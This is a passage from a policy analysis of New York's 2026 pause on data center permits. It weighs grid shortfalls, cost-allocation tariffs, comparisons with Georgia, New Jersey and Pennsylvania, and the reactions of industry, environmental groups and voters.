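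His numbers are consistent only if he had already adjusted them for inflation. A price of 15 cents that grows by 7% a year reaches about 20 cents after four years, even without adding inflation. The timing also proves little, because gas prices surged in the same period. ENGIE's *Inside NYISO's View of Rising Power Prices* (2026), a blog post from an energy supplier, cites Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory research that found US retail rates rose 23% from 2019 to 2024, about as much as consumer prices overall. According to the post, rates closely followed gas prices, with the sharpest swings in states that depend heavily on gas, such as New York.

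Depp cites an analysis by the Electric Power Research Institute, a utility-funded research group, that found higher electricity sales went along with modestly lower retail rates from 2015 to 2024. This is the effect in the second row of the delivery table, where a new customer helps pay for existing lines. E3 also studied four Amazon data centers and found that they paid utilities an average of about $3.4 million a year more than they cost to serve.

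These results are plausible, but they come mostly from a period when the United States had spare generating capacity. New York's 417 MW margin makes it look more like PJM in 2025 than a typical state in 2015. Causation may also run the other way, because companies that use a lot of electricity prefer states where it is cheap. E3 warned that its findings can't predict future costs.

Utilities in other states forecast savings. Georgia regulators approved a plan that should cut a typical household's bill by about $50 a year, largely because of revenue from new large customers under special rates. The utility Entergy expects its agreements with Meta in Louisiana to benefit other customers by about $2.65 billion over 20 years. Both figures depend on the data centers opening and using as much power as planned.

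### Who pays and who connects in the meantime

Even if New York's leaders caused the shortage, as critics argue, the state still has to decide how to handle current requests to connect new data centers. A temporary limit can make sense regardless of who is to blame, just as an engineer would limit the weight on a weak bridge during repairs.

The repairs will take much longer than building a data center, which takes only about two years. Enverus found that generation projects in New York's queue wait more than seven years on average. At that pace, a company that applied today would start building around the beginning of 2034, after the statewide shortage had begun. NYISO now studies projects in groups, which should help, but it warns that many projects that finish their studies never reach construction.

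Hochul has begun to change the policies that critics blame. On the day NYISO announced the projected shortage, she released a plan for about 5 GW of advanced nuclear power, according to the Post-Journal. That is more than twice Indian Point's capacity. NYISO welcomes nuclear development but calls it a longer-term solution, and says New York needs investment in modern gas plants in the near term.

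Until new supply arrives, someone must decide who gets the remaining capacity. Connecting projects in the order they are ready would favor data centers, because developers can build them quickly. That might leave no capacity for a chip factory that took longer to build, even if the state valued its jobs more. Higher prices could also limit demand, as Depp prefers, but households would pay them too.

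The terms on which data centers connect to the grid could matter as much as the number of data centers. When NYISO tested a case in which new data centers can use less power at peak times, the statewide shortfall in 2036 fell from 1,850 MW to about 850 MW. *When data centers use power could shape New York’s grid shortfall* points out that this helps only if operators can count on the cuts when the grid needs them. The state can more easily require reliable cuts before a developer designs a data center than after it opens. A new data center that cuts its use at peak times also adds less to the capacity everyone must buy.

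Critics and the state are closer on who should pay than their language suggests. The Goldwater Institute says large users should pay their own way, and Depp wants them to pay for dedicated grid upgrades and post collateral in case they abandon a project. The New York Public Service Commission is reviewing how to make large customers pay the costs they impose on the electric system.

Depp is right that a moratorium builds no power plants. New York's may prevent some, because a developer planning to generate its own power with gas turbines would need one of the paused air permits. That would delay new supply that ratepayers might not have to pay for. But a data center with its own gas plant can still rely on the grid for backup, and would add emissions in a state whose climate law is meant to reduce them. In *New York reviews AI data centers as report warns of a rush* (2026), the Sierra Club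 estimates that proposed gas plants serving US data centers directly could emit up to 510 million tons of carbon dioxide a year, if developers build and run them all as modeled. It wants New York's regulators to study on-site generation as well as grid connections.

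## Whether New York could have written rules without a pause

New York could probably have written its electricity rules while still processing permits. The state had started work on the rules five months before the order, and Georgia had already adopted similar ones without a statewide pause. The case for pausing is stronger for rules on water, noise and location, which are hard to apply to a data center that already has its permits.

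### What the critics wanted instead

Most critics accept that data centers need rules. The day after Hochul signed the order, ITIF (2026) published a statement in which its president, Daniel Castro, called for "clear, predictable standards" on energy demand, water use and noise. He thought the government should write those rules faster instead of making the industry wait for them. Stacey Sikes of the Long Island Association made a similar point about timing when she told Hughes and Chayes that the global AI race "will not pause for New York."

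Castro didn't say what the standards should be, but Depp is more specific. He argues that a pause treats every project alike, so the state learns nothing about which developers are serious. He says regulators could find out by asking developers for proof that they control their sites, taking deposits that developers forfeit if they make no progress, and removing applications that miss deadlines. Depp also wants rules to depend on a project's effects, not its industry. A 450 MW chemical plant may strain the grid as much as a 450 MW data center, so he would apply the same rule to both.

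In *No Free Ride*, the center-left think tank Third Way also looks for a course between "blanket moratoriums" and "unchecked development." Its example is Jay, Maine, which lost a fifth of its tax base when its largest paper mill closed and then attracted a $550 million data center that must still follow Maine's environmental rules. Jay is an easy case, though, because the town had an empty industrial site and badly needed the money.

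Bruce Blakeman, Hochul's Republican opponent, asked in a debate why she needed time to work out a policy after four years in office, Campbell reported. But there was little to regulate four years earlier, since most of the requests now waiting arrived in 2025. His complaint is fairer when applied to the 18 months before the order.

### How a minimum bill protects other customers

The most common rule is a special tariff, a set of rates and conditions that a utility applies to its largest customers. Depp cites E3's count of at least 38 such tariffs since 2018, 30 of them from 2025 and early 2026. These tariffs mainly guard against developers that request expensive grid equipment and then use less power than they promised, or none.

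In Pennsylvania, the state regulator's staff proposed a model tariff for customers of 50 MW or more. *Emerging Trends in Data Center Tariffs and Rate Design Across the U.S.* (2026), a presentation, describes the tariff's main terms as a contract of at least five years and a minimum charge of 80%, so a customer pays for at least 80% of the capacity it reserved even if it uses less.

Suppose a utility builds lines and a substation for one data center at a cost of $20 million a year for 15 years, or $300 million in all. The data center would cover the whole cost if it used all the capacity it reserved, but it never opens.

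| Contract | Developer pays | Other customers pay |
|---|---|---|
| No minimum bill | $0 | $300 million |
| 5 years, 80% minimum | $80 million | $220 million |
| 15 years, 80% minimum | $240 million | $60 million |

A short contract leaves other customers paying for equipment that lasts much longer, and a minimum bill doesn't protect them if the developer goes bankrupt. Pennsylvania's proposal therefore includes financial security for grid upgrades and a fee for ending the contract early.

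### What happened in Georgia

Amy Bos of NetChoice told WSHU that other states had already found "a successful alternative that doesn't halt investment." Georgia is the best test of that claim because its rule has been in place for almost two years. On January 23, 2025, the Georgia Public Service Commission voted unanimously to let Georgia Power, the state's main utility, charge new data centers in ways that protect other customers, according to the commission's *PSC Approves Rule to Allow New Power Usage Terms for Data Centers* (2025).

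Georgia's rule covers new customers that use more than 100 MW. Georgia Power can set minimum bills and sign contracts of up to 15 years instead of five. It can also charge these customers for power plants and transmission lines as construction proceeds, not just for equipment at their own sites, according to Sightseers Delight's *Georgia PSC approves rule to allow Georgia Power to charge more* (2025).

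The rule permits these terms without setting what data centers pay. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution pointed out that their rates didn't change. The protection depends on what Georgia Power puts in each contract and how closely regulators check it.

The rule didn't drive the industry away. Georgia Power's *PSC approves savings for customers and energy demands* reports that the utility filed contracts for more than 3 GW of new demand in 2025, after it began asking large customers for bigger financial commitments. That December, regulators approved 9,885 MW of new power, most of it for large customers such as data centers, according to the Georgia Public Service Commission's *Georgia PSC Commissioners Approve Agreement for New Power Infrastructure* (2025). This is about 45% of the 22,000 MW Georgia Power already had.

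Georgia Power's contract with OpenAI shows that regulators can win concessions from data centers without a pause. OpenAI will pay for all the infrastructure its complex needs and let the utility cut the complex's supply by up to 1,000 MW when demand peaks, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Georgia Power approves OpenAI contract in Effingham County*. New York's grid operator found that this kind of flexibility could greatly reduce the shortage it expects in the 2030s.

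It is too early to know how much households will benefit. In a filing with the Georgia Public Service Commission, Georgia Power raised its promise of relief for a typical household from $8.50 to $15 a month for 2029 through 2031. The promise depends on regulators approving enough contracts to cover the new power plants. The $15 would offset only about a third of the $43 that rate increases since late 2022 have added to the average bill. The regulators' investigation of fuel costs is still open.

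New York couldn't simply copy Georgia's rule. Georgia Power owns power plants, so it can build one for a data center and put the cost in the data center's contract. New York's utilities mostly buy electricity in wholesale markets, so to keep new demand from raising prices, the state would also need a rule about where a data center's power comes from.

### New Jersey and Pennsylvania

New Jersey's rules are newer and more indirect. Governor Mikie Sherrill signed three laws in early July 2026, a week before Hochul's order. An Earthjustice press release, readMedia's *Governor Hochul* (2026), quotes the New Jersey Monitor's account of what they do:

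- One creates a separate process for setting data centers' electricity rates.
- Another ends a bonus that utilities earn on their investments for belonging to the regional grid.
- The third makes utilities get new state approvals before they build some kinds of transmission lines.

Only the first deals specifically with data centers, and it sets up a process for deciding their rates without setting them. It has no measurable results yet, so New Jersey shows that a state can pass a law without a pause, but not that the law protects customers. Earthjustice praised Sherrill's laws and, in the same press release, urged Hochul to enact the Legislature's pause, so it didn't see New Jersey as an argument against a moratorium.

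Pennsylvania Governor Josh Shapiro published the Governor's Responsible Infrastructure Development (GRID) Standards in May 2026. According to Depp, developers who follow them can get faster permits, tax incentives and coordinated help from the state. In return, they must build, bring or buy their own power, use a growing share of "clean firm" power (clean sources that run in any weather), and meet labor and community-benefit requirements.

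A developer can ignore the GRID Standards and apply for permits in the ordinary way. Pennsylvania can therefore attract developers who want its help, but the standards can't stop a badly planned project whose developer doesn't need that help. The state House voted 134 to 68 in June to write the standards into law. The Senate had not acted by August, and Shapiro said he might use an executive order.

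Depp's reaction shows that critics of the moratorium don't agree on what should replace it. He supports charging data centers for their costs and making them disclose their plans, but objects to Pennsylvania choosing their power sources and labor terms. A developer might find that moving some computing to off-peak hours helps the grid more than a new power plant would, but a fixed quota for clean power wouldn't reward that.

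### What the technology companies promised Trump

Some critics also pointed to a promise that the largest technology companies had already made. In March 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge at the White House. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances Energy Affordability with the Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026), they agreed to:

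- build, bring or buy the power their data centers need;
- pay for all the grid upgrades those data centers require;
- negotiate separate rates with utilities and states, and pay for the power reserved for them whether they use it or not;
- make backup generators available in emergencies;
- hire and train local workers.

If every company kept these promises, New York would have less need for rules on electricity costs. But the pledge is voluntary, and Inside Climate News' *Big Tech Signs Trump Pledge to Pay Data-Center Power Costs* notes that a company can withdraw at any time. Utilities and state regulators would have to put its terms into contracts and rates. Ari Peskoe, who directs Harvard's Electricity Law Initiative, said utilities wanted to attract data centers, so they weren't charging them the full cost of upgrades. The pledge also has no safeguards for water or air quality, two of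 the main subjects of New York's study.

On July 23, nine days after Hochul's order, Trump announced that nearly 200 more utilities, developers, governors and others had joined his pledge to shield consumers from energy cost increases. Boak (2026) reported in *Trump expands pledge aimed at shielding consumers from energy cost hikes* that a House committee had approved a bill requiring data centers to pay for grid upgrades. Boak also quoted Matthew Freedman, a lawyer for a California consumer group, who said companies that signed the pledge were opposing state legislation to enforce the same promises.

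Freedman's complaint is a problem for the critics' proposal, because a state that writes rules while projects continue may face companies that support regulation in general but fight each specific rule. A pause gives those companies a reason to want the rules finished. Pennsylvania gives them a similar reason without a pause, by offering faster permits.

### The case for pausing first

Supporters of the order say requests were arriving faster than the state could write rules. The New York Public Service Commission counted more than 8.3 GW of new requests in 2025, about a quarter of the state's peak demand. Hochul said the scale of 30 pending projects helped persuade her to "step back and let the state take control."

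New York had begun writing rules before the moratorium. In January 2026, Governor Hochul proposed that large power users that create few jobs should generate their own electricity or pay more for it, as Bloomberg reported in *New York Tells Data Centers They Must Pay More for Power* (2026). The Public Service Commission opened its proceeding in February and asked for public comments by April. It set its deadlines for a technical conference and a staff proposal months before the moratorium, and those dates still apply. The pause therefore didn't speed up the electricity rules, which supports the critics.

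The state has also written such a rule before. Some upstate towns run their own utilities and receive a fixed amount of cheap hydropower from the New York Power Authority. When cryptocurrency miners and data centers used it up, the towns had to buy more expensive power and spread the cost over all customers. In 2018, the commission approved a special tariff to protect those customers.

Supporters also argue that projects approved early would escape later rules. How much this matters depends on the rule. Regulators can usually raise the electricity rates of a data center that is already running, unless a long-term contract fixes them. But the state can't easily make an owner move a finished building away from a wetland or replace its cooling system. A town that has approved a project also has little left to bargain with.

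DEC could have processed applications and attached limits on water use or emissions to each permit. That would have taken DEC's staff longer, and developers might have sued over conditions that varied by site. DEC's permits also don't determine who pays for the grid. Hochul wanted the order's "consistent statewide standards," quoted in *‘New York will lead the way’* (Sataua, 2026).

Without a pause, few projects would have escaped the new rules in a single year, because most were still far from construction. But one early approval could matter a lot for a project as large as Stream's 500 MW data center. A pause only on projects above 200 MW, for example, would have covered the greatest risks and let DEC keep reviewing smaller projects.

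### Whether a pause gives the state bargaining power

Hochul's best-known defense of the pause is that companies will return to New York "on our terms." A state can ask for more when a developer can't build without its approval. That leverage is strongest over companies, such as Stream, that have already spent heavily on a New York site.

It works less well on developers who can leave. In the earlier example, a project is worth $100 million to its developer in New York and $85 million in another state, so New York can ask for up to $15 million in extra payments before the developer does better by moving. If the pause delays the project by a year, its value in New York falls to about $90.9 million, and the most the state can ask for falls to about $5.9 million.

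If the pause really delays a project, New York may gain a stronger bargaining position but have less to bargain over. A developer who would have spent the year on grid studies anyway loses nothing by waiting, so the state can still ask for the full $15 million.

Statewide rules can also stop towns from competing to offer developers the easiest terms. Many towns have little experience negotiating with large technology companies, and a common set of starting terms would help them. But the state could have published those terms without holding up any permits.

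### The rules New York is preparing

New York's plans combine several of the tools used in other states.

| Plan | What a developer would have to do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Energize NY | Supply its own power or pay more for electricity | Regulators are still working on the details |
| Grid Acceleration Fund | Help pay for grid upgrades in advance | DPS must consider it but doesn't have to create it |
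| Community Investment Framework | Offer about $1 million in local benefits per MW | Guidance for local negotiations |

The fund could go further than Georgia's minimum bills. According to ISOC LIVE's *New York State E.O. 62*, a summary of the order, developers might also have to support new clean power, use less electricity when the grid is strained and pay into an insurance pool. The pool could help if a developer canceled a project after a utility had built equipment for it, because it would spread the risk over the whole industry instead of relying on one company's ability to pay, as a minimum bill does. Careful developers might object to covering the failures of reckless ones.

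A memo from the law firm Hodgson Russ, *New York State Issues Data Center Community Investment Framework Policy Outline* (2026), describes the suggested community payment as significantly higher than what host communities typically receive. The New Jersey Economic Development Authority's *Comprehensive Plan on Data Centers* cites Cedar Rapids, Iowa, where Google agreed to pay up to $400,000 a year per building for up to 20 years. That comes to at most $8 million per building, compared with $50 million for the smallest project New York's order covers.

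The payment looks more affordable as a share of a large AI data center's cost, and would add less than 3% to the cost of Stream's project. Towns can also negotiate a different amount, and Hodgson Russ noted it was unclear whether the state would ever make the framework binding.

Reinvent Albany worries more about how towns will use the money. Its *Recommendations for ESD’s Community Investment Framework for Governor’s Data Center Moratorium* (2026) warns that such agreements often amount to "pay-offs" that win over local officials and residents without reducing a project's harms. The group wants the money spent mostly on things a data center affects, such as the power grid and wastewater plants, and not on child care or school programs. It also wants developers to return subsidies if they don't deliver the jobs they promised.

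Reinvent Albany and Depp both distrust deals that combine tax breaks for a developer with unrelated gifts to a town, though they have little else in common. If New York's final rules encouraged such deals, developers would pay more, but neighbors might still hear noise from the data centers.

### Why Tech:NYC came to prefer the order

The technology industry is divided over the moratorium. Tech:NYC, whose members include Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, preferred the order to the Act, according to its president, Julie Samuels. She told Campbell in October that Hochul had taken a "pretty moderate position."

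Samuels had been much more critical in July. "Twelve months is far too long," she said in a statement quoted by WAMC's *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium* (2026). She also warned that companies would move their investments elsewhere. The two statements are compatible if Tech:NYC dislikes the pause but dislikes the Act more. By October, Hochul had only a few months left to sign or veto the Act, so the group had good reason to praise her milder version.

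Tech:NYC's members may also have less to lose from the pause than the companies in the Data Center Coalition. A large AI company can use data centers across the country, while a developer with a single site upstate is tied to that site. Tech:NYC's support is therefore weak evidence that the pause does no harm. It does suggest that some of the industry's most important customers still expect to do business in New York and worry more about the Act's lower threshold and permanent rules than about a year's delay.

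### Environmental groups and voters

Environmental groups draw the opposite conclusion from the same comparison. In *Governor Hochul Signs First In Nation Pause on Data Center Permits*, Alliance for Green Economy welcomed the order for protecting "some communities" but asked Hochul to sign the Act because it would protect more. Vanessa Fajans-Turner of Environmental Advocates NY called the moratorium a step in the right direction and said the state needed lasting protections. On December 2, Dalban reported that lawmakers still thought the moratorium didn't go far enough.

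These groups agree with the industry that the permanent rules matter more than the pause. A year without permits won't settle their disagreement about what those rules should require.

Voters mostly sided with Hochul in Siena University's August poll. In Siena's September poll, 63% said they wouldn't want a data center near their area even after the pause ends, according to Campbell.

The polls help explain why Hochul acted, but they don't resolve the economic objections. Voters can support a pause and still lose jobs or tax revenue because of it, and a survey can't show how many developers will leave. The September result also suggests a problem with setting rules without a pause. Clear state standards might reassure some residents, but a developer who meets all of them could still face opposition from a town board like Lansing's.
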